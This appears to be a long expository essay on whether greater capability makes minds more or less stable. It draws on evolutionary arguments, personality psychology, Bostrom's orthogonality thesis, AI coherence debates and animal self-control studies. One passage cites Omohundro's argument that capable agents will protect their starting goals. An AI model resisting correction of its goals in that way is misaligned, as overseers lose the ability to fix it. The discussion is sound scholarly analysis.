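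Some process has usually organised designed and selected systems. Engineers divide software into modules so that a fault in one does not spread to the rest, and they discard designs that crash. An unstable ecosystem loses species until the remaining ones can coexist. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain why his raters found living creatures more coherent than AI models, since extra intelligence persists only if animals can use it to survive and reproduce. But he adds that evolution doesn't always favour coherence. Peahens prefer peacocks with large tails, so large tails evolve even though they make life harder for the species as a whole.

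### The evolutionary argument

If a single mutation could make people much more intelligent without any drawback, it would probably have spread through the population long ago. In *Algernon's Law*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) stated this reasoning as a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from a story by Daniel Keyes in which surgery makes Algernon, a laboratory mouse, brilliant for a short time before its mind fails.

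Yudkowsky expected the drawbacks of greater ability to come mainly from competition for resources inside the brain. If one ability gets more neurons, others get fewer, and the favoured ability may also distort how the rest work. He thought the brain had expanded so recently that most of the improvements still to evolve would be small, such as making people less prone to insanity. If so, human capability has grown faster than the mechanisms that keep it stable.

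But an evolutionary disadvantage is anything that leaves a person with fewer descendants, and it need not involve instability. A cleverer brain might just need more food. For the rule to support the view that greater capability reduces stability, at least part of the disadvantage must be a loss of self-control, monitoring or another kind of stability.

Drugs that people take to improve attention and memory provide some evidence about where the price falls. Two psychologists at the University of Basel reviewed this evidence in 2011 and distinguished two kinds of trade-off. The first arises within a single ability, because it is possible to have too much of it. Staying focused on one goal is useful, but someone who never gives up on a failing approach will do badly. Suppose a person gains *F*(*t*) by working on something for a time *t* and then needs a time *T* to switch to something else.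 Their average gain is highest when they stop at the time *t*\* for which

*F*′(*t*\*) = *F*(*t*\*) / (*t*\* + *T*).

In words, they should stop when the current rate of gain has fallen to the average they can achieve overall. The psychologists illustrated this with *F*(*t*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−0.6*t*</sup> and a switching time of 5 seconds, which makes it best to stop after about 2.9 seconds. Stopping after 1 second lowers the average gain by 28%, and stopping after 10 seconds lowers it by 36%. A drug that lengthens attention should therefore help people who switch too soon and harm those who already persist long enough. Some results fit this prediction. The stimulant modafinil improved the performance of people with lower IQs but not of those with higher IQs, and amphetamine made high performers worse at a word-association task.

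The second kind of trade-off is between abilities. Suppose two abilities share 100 units of some resource, and the performance of each equals the square root of its share. With 50 units each, both perform at 7.07. If 20 units move from the second ability to the first, the first gains 1.30 and the second loses 1.59. Once evolution has reached the best division, any further shift reduces their combined performance. The psychologists cite the Russian memory performer Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed limitless but who struggled to recognise faces because he noticed every change of expression. High doses of caffeine can likewise cause anxiety and unsteady hands.

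Most of these examples show one ability improving at the expense of another, which is different from a loss of stability. The anxiety caused by caffeine is closer to a loss of stability, but it is a drug effect and does not show that naturally intelligent people are more anxious. One of the reported drawbacks could even be a benefit. People with a large working memory often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they have been told to ignore, which suggests they are better at staying on task.

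### Where the evolutionary argument fails

Yudkowsky wrote that people could outwit his law, though not by accident. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) explain when this is possible, developing an argument that Bostrom and Sandberg first made in *The Wisdom of Nature*. They advise anyone who proposes a way to improve people to ask why evolution has not already produced it, and they give three kinds of satisfactory answer.

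The first is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns the figure is around 60%. A larger brain was therefore a serious risk when food was scarce, and the size of the birth canal limited how large a baby's head could be. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have weakened both constraints, so more intelligence might now require only a few extra meals, with no loss of stability. Other trade-offs are harder to judge. A drug that reduces the need for sleep would give people more waking hours, but it could also do serious hidden harm, because scientists do not fully understand what sleep does.

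The second answer is that evolution could not produce the improvement, or has not had time to. No animal could grow a silicon chip. Evolution also can't reach an improvement gradually when every small step towards it makes things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the human appendix as a possible example. People might be better off without it, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become dangerously inflamed, so evolution may be unable to shrink it away. Useful mutations also spread slowly. One that raises reproductive success by 0.1% may need 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it, or about 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. An engineer can make several changes at once, including some that would be harmful alone but compensate for each other.

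The third answer is that evolution favours reproduction, which is often not what people want, as their use of contraceptives shows. Yudkowsky suggested that evolution also limited people's willpower, because someone who could always resist temptation might have fewer children. For example, a hungry man with perfect self-control might starve rather than steal bread. If that is why willpower is limited, people could in principle have much more of it without being less intelligent.

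The evolutionary argument also has little bearing on ordinary differences between people. It concerns large, simple improvements beyond the normal human range, so it gives no reason to expect the cleverer of two siblings to be less stable. It applies even less directly to AI systems, since natural selection has not had thousands of generations to find and use up the easy improvements to them. Trade-offs between abilities can still arise in a model of fixed size, but its developers can build a larger one, and they don't face the limit that the birth canal places on the size of a baby's head.

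## The case that capability and stability are separate dimensions

Capability and stability may come from different sources in a mind, so greater capability may not make it more or less stable. Several psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have described minds in terms of two dimensions. Their accounts seem to support this view, though they divide the mind differently, and in some of them neither dimension is stability.

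### What "separate" can mean

Length and width are distinct properties of a sheet of paper, since a paper mill could produce any combination of them. But they are strongly correlated among the sheets that people actually make, so the longer sheets in a stationery shop are usually wider too. The word "orthogonal" tends to hide the difference between distinct and uncorrelated properties. Statisticians usually use it for variables that are uncorrelated, while people who write about AI often use it for properties that can occur in any combination.

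To find out whether two traits are distinct, psychologists often check whether each helps to predict some outcome once they have taken the other into account. In an invented example, intelligence correlates at 0.5 with how well people manage their money, a habit of double-checking correlates at 0.4 with it, and intelligence and the habit correlate at 0.3 with each other. Intelligence alone accounts for 0.5² = 25% of the differences in money management. Together, intelligence and the habit account for

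(0.5² + 0.4² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 32%.

The extra 7 percentage points show that the habit is not the same thing as intelligence, even though more intelligent people have more of it. They don't show what would happen to the habit if someone became more intelligent. To find that out, a researcher needs a case in which something changes one trait but not the other.

### The algorithmic mind and the reflective mind

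A shop takes 20% off the price of a coat, then another 20% off the reduced price. The coat is now 36% cheaper, because the second cut applies to a smaller price, but many people first think it is 40% cheaper. Most adults know enough arithmetic to work this out, so those who get it wrong usually do so because they had no reason to stop and check.

Evans and Stanovich (2013) explain such mistakes by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. Fast, automatic processes supply a default answer, and people give that answer unless slower reasoning intervenes. This slower reasoning lets people think about hypothetical situations and relies heavily on working memory.

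Keith Stanovich, one of the two psychologists, also divides the slower kind of thinking into two levels. The algorithmic mind carries out the reasoning, which includes keeping an imagined situation separate from the real one while working through it. The reflective mind detects that the automatic answer needs interrupting and starts the reasoning. Stanovich argues that differences in IQ scores mostly reflect the algorithmic mind. That makes sense, because people taking an IQ test already know they should think hard.

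Stanovich's main evidence is that people's thinking dispositions, such as a tendency to set aside irrelevant context, predict how well they reason even after researchers control for intelligence. This shows that intelligence and good reasoning are distinct, but they are still correlated. More intelligent people do better on a wide range of reasoning tasks, and he stresses that the correlation is never negative.

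The reflective mind resembles monitoring, since it notices when a first answer may be wrong. Self-control involves both the reflective and the algorithmic mind. Stanovich holds that tests of "executive functioning", which include tests of how well people suppress a habitual response, measure the algorithmic mind. On his model, a dieter needs the reflective mind to notice that they should resist a slice of cake, and the algorithmic mind to resist it. His division therefore splits self-control in two instead of separating capability from stability. It also has little to do with whether people keep the same aims for years.

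### Stability and Plasticity in personality

Personality psychologists describe people using five broad traits, called the Big Five: Extraversion, Neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious or upset), Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness/Intellect. These traits are correlated in a way that suggests two broader traits, Stability and Plasticity, although researchers at first assumed the five were independent. Stability combines low Neuroticism with Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, and Plasticity combines Extraversion with Openness/Intellect.

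*Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (DeYoung, 2014) explains personality by treating a person as a system that pursues goals and corrects itself. Once a goal is active, the person chooses an action, carries it out, interprets the result and compares it with the goal. If the two don't match, they try something else or give up the goal. Most of these steps overlap, because people can watch, judge and plan while they act. DeYoung attributes differences in personality traits to variation in the settings of the mechanisms that run this cycle.

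*Metatraits of the big five differentially predict engagement and restraint of behavior* relates Stability to holding back from actions and Plasticity to engaging in them. It also describes a theory that Stability depends on the brain's serotonin system and Plasticity on its dopamine system. Wilmot's dissertation found that Stability was the strongest predictor of counterproductive behaviour, while Plasticity was the strongest predictor of leadership. We would not expect these differences if the two were a single trait.

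Some of the correlation among the Stability traits may come from how people describe themselves. Replication Index's blog post *More Madness than Genius* (2022) examines two scales that psychologists use to detect people who present themselves too favourably. The scales' correlations with the three Stability traits ranged in size from 0.24 to 0.42, but none of their correlations with the Plasticity traits exceeded 0.14. A high Stability score could therefore partly reflect a wish to look good. But Pham's *Stability and Plasticity*, a university news report, describes a newer study in which DeYoung and his collaborators used peer ratings as well as self-ratings, with samples from several cultures, and concluded that the two traits are not statistical artifacts. Peer ratings help because a friend has less reason to flatter someone than that person does.

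DeYoung's Stability covers much of what is relevant here, particularly self-control, but it is not the same as consistency. Someone who worries every day of their life has consistently high Neuroticism and low Stability. DeYoung notes that how much a person's behaviour varies can itself count as a trait.

The larger problem is that Plasticity is a tendency to explore, not a measure of capability. A shy person may be much better at solving problems than an outgoing, curious one. DeYoung's theory therefore separates stability from exploration but leaves open how stability relates to intelligence. Some personality traits do go with higher intelligence and others with lower.

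### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals (the things an agent wants for their own sake) as orthogonal, meaning that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about writing out the longest possible list of prime numbers. The argument is that intelligence helps an agent find good plans, whatever it wants to achieve.

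This orthogonality thesis concerns which goals an agent has, while stability concerns whether it keeps them. The thesis is consistent with an agent that wants to collect stamps on Monday and burn them on Tuesday, and with one that keeps a single strange goal forever. Someone can therefore accept both the thesis and Omohundro's argument that capable agents will protect whatever goals they start with.

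The qualifications Bostrom adds to his thesis are more relevant to stability. He allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these take memory and processing power. He also mentions "dynamical constraints" on minds that can modify themselves. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid "might not remain intelligent for long". Such a mind is possible but unstable, because it would soon turn itself into something else.

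*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) notes that Bostrom called the constraints on the thesis weak in a 2012 paper but dropped the word from the version in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. The essay argues that the constraints are so extensive that they defeat the thesis, because vast numbers of goals are too complex for a given mind to hold and vast numbers of others would undermine themselves over time.

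This objection doesn't refute a claim about what is possible in principle, since a combination that doesn't last is still possible. But it is a good objection to using the thesis to predict what self-modifying AI systems will be like. After many rounds of modification, systems will have whichever combinations of intelligence and goals survive the process, and the thesis doesn't specify which ones those are.

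### Learning and doing

*Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, an essay by the technology theorist Eric Drexler on AI Prospects, divides intelligence into learning and competence. People call children intelligent for what they can learn, and adults for what they can do. A child may have few skills but learn quickly, while an expert with anterograde amnesia, which prevents a person from forming new memories, may have great skill but learn nothing. This is strong evidence that learning and competence are separate, because the amnesia removes the ability to learn but leaves the expert's skill.

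Healthy people always learn as they act, but AI developers usually separate learning from action. They train and test a model before releasing it, and the released model works without further training. Drexler complains that much of the AI safety literature is instead about hypothetical systems that modify themselves while they act. He thinks real AI systems can be more stable and easier to manage than these.

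Stability is distinct from both learning and competence, but it depends partly on whether a competent system keeps learning. A model that stops learning on release can't pick up new goals from its work, which helps with goal constancy. It can still be inconsistent, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the repeated search task. But it also can't learn from its mistakes, so it may make the same one with every user until its developers retrain it.

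How long the separation lasts depends on what developers choose to build. AI systems already do some of the work of developing new AI. Drexler regards this work as a series of ordinary research tasks, whose results people can test before using them. His argument is weaker for a system that updates itself without waiting for people to test the changes.

### Relative and absolute coherence

In a company of eight employees, everyone knows what everyone else is doing. A company of a hundred thousand can do far more, but its departments duplicate each other's work and start conflicting projects. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post criticising the study by Hägele and colleagues, gave Google as an example and proposed separate names for the two qualities. *Relative coherence* is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could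 after small rearrangements. *Absolute coherence* is the ability to put many things together.

The commenter thought that capability often rises while relative coherence falls. A student who learns a textbook chapter superficially can solve its exercises, but may not see how the new theorems relate to the rest of mathematics. An infant uses its handful of possible actions well to get food and sleep, while an adult has far more possible actions and leaves many opportunities unused.

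This distinction explains some of the disagreement over the hot mess theory. Critics who reply that AI systems now complete longer and longer projects are talking about absolute coherence, which is mostly capability. The scientists in Sohl-Dickstein's survey may have been judging something closer to relative coherence. In the same discussion, a researcher on the study by Hägele and colleagues accepted that calling their measure "coherence" had caused confusion, because the word has several other meanings.

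Relative coherence is closer to stability, but it isn't the same thing. A person who keeps making and breaking the same resolution has low relative coherence, due to a failure of self-control. So does the student, whose new knowledge is poorly connected but doesn't disturb anything they knew before. Another commenter distinguished parts that work against each other from parts that merely miss a chance to help each other. Only the first kind makes a mind unstable. Having many goals doesn't necessarily make a mind unstable either. Someone who runs a bakery, plays the violin and raises three children is unstable only if these activities keep undoing one another.

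In practice, capability and relative coherence can also diverge because people improve them in different ways. A person might become more capable by taking a course or finding a better job, and more coherent by spending a month working out what they really want. These activities compete for time, so an agent that knows about its inner conflicts may sensibly leave some of them alone if the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. A counterargument is that inner conflict disrupts long projects, so an agent that takes them on will have to deal with at least the conflicts that get in the way.

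Sohl-Dickstein's point that an agent can lose coherence and still become more effective rests on a rough formula:

effective capability = raw capability × fraction used coherently.

The table applies it to two invented systems. The last two columns show how much capability each system does not use coherently, and how much useful work is left if that capability undoes an equal amount.

| System | Raw capability | Fraction used coherently | Effective capability | Not used coherently | Left if the rest undoes useful work |
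|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 80 | 40 |

B is less coherent than A but achieves 50% more. A less coherent system achieves more if its advantage in raw capability is proportionally larger than its disadvantage in coherence. A's coherence is 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 times B's, so B would have achieved more than A with any raw capability above 133.

The formula treats incoherent effort as wasted but harmless, like that of an office worker who daydreams for two-fifths of the day. Incoherent effort can also undo useful work, as it would if the worker spent that time deleting colleagues' files. The last column assumes this more harmful case, and A then achieves more than B because B has four times as much incoherent effort.

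Sohl-Dickstein thinks researchers can measure effective capability, the product of intelligence and coherence, by experiment. But an effective capability of 120 could be 200 × 0.6 or 150 × 0.8, so researchers would also need to measure intelligence or coherence separately. For AI models, he suggests representing intelligence by the number of parameters or the amount of computing power used in training, and testing coherence by making small changes to a task.

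### Stability as part of intelligence

Suppose an AI model scores 70% on a reasoning test, and a day later, in a new session, scores only 30% on similar problems. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, uses this example to argue that the first score measured something temporary. Reynolds sees general intelligence as a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them working together under stress. For instance, when stress weakens a person's working memory, they can compensate by managing their attention or relying on what they already know. Reynolds compares this to a biological species, whose members share many traits because of reproduction and common ancestry. If Reynolds is right, stability is part of intelligence and not a separate dimension.

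He proposes three measures of stability, each running from 0 to 1. Profile stability is whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when testers impose delays, reword questions or take away its tools. Durable learning is how much of what it has been taught it retains over several days. Error decay is whether it makes fewer mistakes when it tries again, and the formula is

error decay = *I* × (1 − *B*),

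where *I* is the proportion of the original error rate that has gone by the last attempt, and *B* is the share of all the movement between attempts that was in the wrong direction. If the error rate over five attempts is 80%, 50%, 60%, 30% and 20%, then *I* is 0.75. The total movement is 80 percentage points, of which 10 were in the wrong direction, so *B* is 0.125 and the score is about 0.66.

Reynolds multiplies the three measures and takes the cube root, so that strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67.

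Error decay measures repair, and profile stability is a form of robustness. Durable learning is closer to memory, which many people would count as a capability. None of the three covers self-control or goal constancy, so an AI that adopted a new goal every week could still score well. Reynolds also points out that if all of a system's scores halve, profile stability stays at 1 because the pattern is unchanged, so he wants testers to report the overall drop as well.

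His disagreement with the separate-dimensions view is smaller than it first appears. He plots breadth of capability and stability on two axes, and one of his invented systems scores 55% on capability but 0.91 on stability. He also predicts that when two AI systems score nearly the same on a one-off test but differ clearly in stability, the more stable one will do better on long tasks within six months of release. This prediction would make no sense if capability and stability could not vary separately. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the word "intelligence" should cover both.

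Reynolds's figures are all illustrative, and he presents no data from real systems. But researchers can use his prediction to test whether stability is worth measuring separately. He accepts that his framework would need to be abandoned or substantially revised if adding stability scores to ordinary test scores does not improve predictions of how AI systems perform in use.

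## Self-control, breakdown and brain size across animal species

Biologists have found signs that cleverer species control themselves better but also break down more easily. Most of this research uses brain size as a stand-in for general capability. Absolute brain size is the volume of the brain, and relative brain size is how much larger the brain is than expected for the animal's body weight. The two can rank species differently. An elephant has a much larger brain than a capuchin monkey, but a smaller one for its body weight. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) describes two problems that have long troubled this research, which are how to measure brain size and how to measure mental abilities and compare them between species.

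### Two tests across 36 species

In *The Evolution of Self-Control*, MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds on two tasks, though not every species did both.

In the *cylinder task*, an experimenter puts food in the middle of an opaque tube that is open at both ends. The animal first has to fetch the food through an end on four trials out of five. The experimenter then switches to a transparent tube for ten more trials. The animal can see the food through the wall and is tempted to reach straight for it. If it bumps into the front of the tube before going round to an open end, it fails the trial.

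The *A-not-B task* uses three containers in a row. The experimenter repeatedly hides food in container A, at one end, until the animal has found it there three times running. On the test trial, the experimenter puts the food in A again, then moves it to the container at the other end while the animal watches. An animal that still searches A has failed to drop a habit that no longer works. *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014), a press release from the University of California, Berkeley, reports that squirrels and gerbils tended to make this mistake.

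Closely related species such as chimpanzees and bonobos resemble each other because they share ancestors, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. MacLean and colleagues adjusted for this. After the adjustment, absolute brain volume accounted for 43 to 60% of the differences between species in the cylinder scores and in the average of the two tasks. Relative brain size accounted for only 3% of the differences in the average. Among primates alone, the figures were 55 to 68% for absolute size and 18 to 30% for relative size.

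The A-not-B results were weaker. Asian elephants had the largest brains of any species in the study and the lowest score. Without the elephants, brain volume predicted scores well across the remaining species, but still not among non-primates.

Animals with large brains usually have large bodies too. Across all species, body weight alone predicted average scores almost as well as brain volume alone. Brain volume was clearly the better predictor only among primates.

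MacLean and colleagues also found that field researchers had reported more tool use, deception and newly invented behaviour in the primate species that scored well. These species ranked higher on a general intelligence factor that earlier researchers had derived from such reports, even after allowing for how much each species had been studied. This supports the view that capability and self-control go together. But getting food out of a tube is itself a small problem, so the correlation may partly be between two measures of problem solving.

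### Small brains with high scores

Only seven of the 36 species were birds, and none belonged to the crow genus, *Corvus*. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports how five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows performed on the cylinder task. The table compares their scores with some of those that MacLean and colleagues collected.

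| Species | Correct trials | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1% | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97.0% | 5.2 |
| Bonobo | 95.0% | 341.3 |
| Coyote | 95.0% | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92.0% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80.0% | 89.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |

The jackdaws did slightly better than the gorillas, although jackdaw brains are about 94 times smaller. Coyotes also did better than wolves, close relatives with larger brains. But when Kabadayi and colleagues compared ten bird species, those with larger brains did better, whether they used absolute or relative brain size. Brain size may therefore predict which of two birds or two primates has more self-control, but not whether a bird has more than a primate.

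Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons might explain the scores better than brain volume, because a bigger brain does not always contain more neurons. Cats are hard to fit into either explanation. In *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018) found that cats can match apes and crows on the cylinder task despite having much smaller brains. However, the cats did significantly worse with smaller cylinders than with large ones. A cat's self-control presumably does not change with the size of the cylinder, so the score must partly depend on the equipment.

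### Self-control, experience or motivation

Experience with glass and clear plastic probably affects the score too. An animal that has never encountered a transparent barrier may reach for the food because it doesn't know anything is in the way. Kabadayi and colleagues reanalysed the earlier bird data and found that four species, including zebra finches and song sparrows, improved significantly over the ten trials, which is consistent with learning about the tube. The ravens, jackdaws and crows showed no such improvement, but they had lived with transparent objects since they were young.

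MacLean and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They reported that previous experience of cognitive tests did not predict the scores, and that different populations of the same species had similar scores, with a correlation of 0.95 on the cylinder task. But that correlation came from only five species, and an animal can take part in many tests without encountering a transparent barrier.

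Motivation is harder to rule out. Every animal had to fetch food from the opaque tube before the test began, which shows that it wanted the food, but some species may have wanted it more than others. A very hungry animal has to restrain a stronger impulse than one that has just eaten, so it could fail more often even with the same self-control.

The A-not-B task has other faults. Each animal got only one test trial, and the task also requires memory and attention. Kabadayi and colleagues describe a study in which New Caledonian crows did better after training to follow human hand movements. They also object that searching the middle container apparently counted as a failure of self-control, although the animals had never found food there and so had no habit to resist. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, a 2025 reanalysis, found that only monkeys and apes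 scored above chance (one in three), and treats this as evidence that only they have this kind of self-control. But the other groups contained few species, and MacLean and colleagues did find a link between brain volume and cylinder scores among non-primates.

Some researchers reject the label "self-control" for the two tasks. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, argues that the tasks give no insight into how self-control evolved. Kabadayi and colleagues agree with Beran that the tasks only require an animal to hold back a useless movement, which they call *motor self-regulation*. They keep the term *self-control* for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later. Holding back a movement is still self-control in a broad sense, but a minimal form of it, and a person who can do it may still be very bad at saving money.

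### Waiting for something better

Tests of delayed reward come closer to what people usually mean by self-control. Great apes, crows and parrots tolerate longer delays than most other species tested, according to *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* All three groups are considered intelligent, so these results fit the view that capability brings self-control.

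Other researchers have looked for the same link among individuals of one species. Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022), in *Waiting for a better possibility*, gave ten Eurasian jays a choice between food they could have at once and food they preferred but would get only if they kept waiting. The jays also took five tests of learning and spatial ability. Some jays waited much longer than others, and those that did better on the tests tended to wait longer.

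With ten birds, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the study could detect only a strong link and could not measure its size precisely. A calm temperament could also explain the link, since a calm bird may find it easier both to wait and to concentrate on a test.

Similar findings in very different animals give the jay result some support. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* cites research by Beran and Hopkins that links general intelligence to self-control in chimpanzees. Schnell and colleagues mention a recently reported link between self-control and intelligence in cuttlefish, which are molluscs only very distantly related to apes and birds. If the link has appeared separately in such distant lineages, it is less likely to be peculiar to the primate brain. However, all three results compare individuals, so they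 do not show that more intelligent species wait longer.

### Knowing when memory has failed

An animal that can tell when it has forgotten something can avoid acting on a guess. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on Arctic foxes, describes a 2001 experiment in which Robert Hampton tested whether rhesus macaques can do this. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick its match. On some trials the monkey could decline the test and take a less preferred food instead. The monkeys' memory got worse as the delay grew, and they declined tests after long delays. When they could decline, they stayed accurate on the tests they took, even after long delays.

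Simple learning could explain much of this. The monkeys may have learned that long delays usually end without a reward, and declined tests for that reason, without judging their own memory. Researchers can check this by comparing how well a monkey does on tests it chooses to take with how well it does on tests it is forced to take after the same delay.

For example, suppose a monkey has to choose between four pictures, and after a certain delay it remembers the right one 60% of the time. When it has forgotten, it guesses and is right a quarter of the time. On forced tests its accuracy is

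0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%.

If an animal declines tests because of the delay alone, the tests it accepts are no easier than those it declines, and its accuracy on them is still 70%. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, its accuracy on the tests it accepts rises to 100%. The macaques' continued accuracy at long delays therefore suggests that they were responding to the state of their memory.

*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* also found that macaques were more accurate on the tests they chose than on those they were forced to take. That comparison pooled easy and hard tests, and the monkeys avoided the hard ones, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison within one level of difficulty.

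A subtler version of the sceptical explanation, still possible, is that the monkey has learned to associate a weak memory with failure, just as it might learn to associate a red light with failure. This would matter a great deal for whether monkeys reflect on their own minds, but less for stability, because a monkey that learned the habit this way would still avoid relying on a bad memory.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether larger-brained species monitor themselves better. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, reports that most laboratory studies of monitoring in monkeys have used rhesus macaques. It also reports no significant differences between great ape species, but all great apes have large brains.

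### Clever parrots in cages

The evidence for greater fragility comes mainly from captive parrots. For *Nature calls* (2021), Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues surveyed the owners of 1,378 pet parrots from 50 species about repetitive abnormal behaviour, such as pacing the same route, twirling the head, biting at the cage bars and plucking out their own feathers. Biologists treat such behaviour as a sign that an animal's surroundings are, or once were, bad for it.

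In captivity, species with relatively large brains made more repetitive movements. Relative brain size accounted for 19% of the differences between species in whole-body movements such as pacing and 26% in mouth movements such as bar-biting. Mellor and colleagues allowed for body weight, shared ancestry and the type of cage, and the result did not depend on any single species.

Their other measures did not show the same pattern. Feather damage was unrelated to brain size and was more common in species whose natural food, such as nuts, takes a lot of handling. Across 115 species, brain size did not predict how many chicks hatched in breeding centres. Mellor and colleagues suspect that the hatching result is misleading, because inbreeding and artificial incubation also affect hatching. They also suggest that small-brained parrots may suffer just as much in cages but become inactive, which a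 survey of repetitive behaviour would miss. Repetitive behaviour did not increase with the number of new feeding methods that observers had reported for a species in the wild, so the link between intelligence and repetitive behaviour depends on accepting relative brain size as a measure of intelligence.

The parrot study does not necessarily contradict the 36-species study, because the two used different measures of brain size. Mellor and colleagues measured relative brain size in parrots, but relative brain size predicted almost none of the differences in self-control across the 36 species. Self-control and resistance to breakdown are also different kinds of stability, so a species could be good at holding back a movement and still start pacing after years in a small cage.

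The parrot evidence also doesn't show that large-brained species are weaker in general. Monk parakeets are particularly prone to pacing and bar-biting in captivity, but escaped or released ones have established themselves very successfully in new countries. Large-brained birds generally do better than others when people move them to a new wild habitat. Unlike a new habitat, a cage offers little to explore and few problems to solve. In Ashby's terms, it removes most of the responses a clever bird could use.

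Mellor and colleagues consider several ways a cage could cause the behaviour. The bird may be bored and trying to stimulate itself, or it may be trying to get out. In either case, better surroundings should help quickly. A third possibility is that deprivation early in life disrupts brain development. A bird harmed in this way might keep pacing in a good aviary, so an unsuitable environment could give an individual a lasting weakness that its species does not otherwise have.

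### Efficient neurons and robust neurons

Another argument for fragility starts with how neurons carry information. *The neural code of perceptual inference*, a 2026 review, distinguishes efficient codes, in which each neuron carries unique information, from robust codes, in which many neurons carry the same information. *Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes* explains that repetition helps because single neurons are unreliable. If several carry the same signal, the rest of the brain can still receive it when one misfires.

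A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose three neurons each send a yes or a no, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. If they answer three different questions, together they can send 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different messages, but the whole message is correct only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. If all three answer the same question and the majority decides, they can send only two messages, but the answer is correct

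0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 ≈ 97%

of the time.

In 2019, Pryluk and colleagues applied this idea to species by comparing neurons in people and macaques. They concluded that human neurons were more efficient and macaque neurons more robust, and suggested that this might help explain why people are prone to mental disorders. If they are right, human intelligence depends partly on neurons that are less protected against error.

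However, the trade-off is strict only if the number of neurons is fixed. With nine neurons, a brain could use three for each of the three questions, send all eight messages, and get the whole message right about 92% of the time. Human brains are much larger than macaque brains, so people could have more efficient neurons and still have enough repetition where they need it.

One brain can also use both kinds of code. *A Novel Major Output Target for Pheromone-Sensitive Projection Neurons in Male Moths* describes some neurons that send a fast, uniform signal, apparently to control urgent behaviour, and others that identify and remember smells precisely. It suggests that this division of labour may be a way to handle the trade-off. Evidence about single neurons therefore cannot show how easily a whole person or monkey is disrupted.

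### Fast-evolving neurons and autism

Genetic evidence has led to a similar proposal about human evolution. Starr and Fraser (2025), in *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type*, analysed data on more than a million neurons from six species. They found that common types of neuron usually evolve more slowly than rare ones, probably because a harmful change to a common type does more damage. In one region of the cortex, the correlation between how common a type was and how much its gene activity had changed between humans and marmosets (small monkeys) was −0.84.

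They then separated the changes in the human line from those in the chimpanzee line. The correlation was −0.77 for chimpanzees but only −0.19 for humans. The most common type of neuron, which is found in the upper layers of the cortex and connects one cortical area to another, was the main exception. It had changed much faster in humans than expected from its abundance, and researchers think it is important for distinctively human thought.

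In the same neurons, genes associated with autism had become much less active in the human line, and the pattern suggested that natural selection had favoured the change. Starr and Fraser propose that lower activity gave our ancestors some benefit but left the neurons easier to disturb, which made autism more common. This would be the kind of hidden drawback that Algernon's Law predicts.

Several steps in the proposal are uncertain. The benefit is unknown and may have had nothing to do with intelligence. It is also hard to show that autism is more common in people than in other primates. Researchers have seen autism-like behaviour in monkeys but have studied few animals, and traits that involve speech cannot appear in a species that doesn't talk. Fraser also cautioned that the results do not necessarily mean that autism itself was an advantage (Stanford University, 2025).

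Autism is also a poor measure of instability, because many autistic people keep to routines and interests more consistently than other people do. The proposal gives a possible reason why a change in the human brain could make its development more sensitive to disturbance, but it does not show that people are worse at controlling themselves or recovering from mistakes.

### The missing measurement

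None of these comparisons between species measures repair. To do so, a researcher would record how often animals of many species show some abnormal behaviour in good surroundings (*B*), how often they show it during a disturbance (*D*), and how often they show it after the disturbance ends (*A*). The share of the disruption that has gone is then

recovery = (*D* − *A*) / (*D* − *B*).

The figures in this invented example are percentages of the day spent pacing:

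| Species | Before | During | After | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-brained | 5 | 25 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Small-brained | 5 | 10 | 9 | 0.2 |

The large-brained species was disturbed more, but it also recovered far better. Researchers who surveyed the birds only during the disturbance would conclude that the large-brained species was more fragile.

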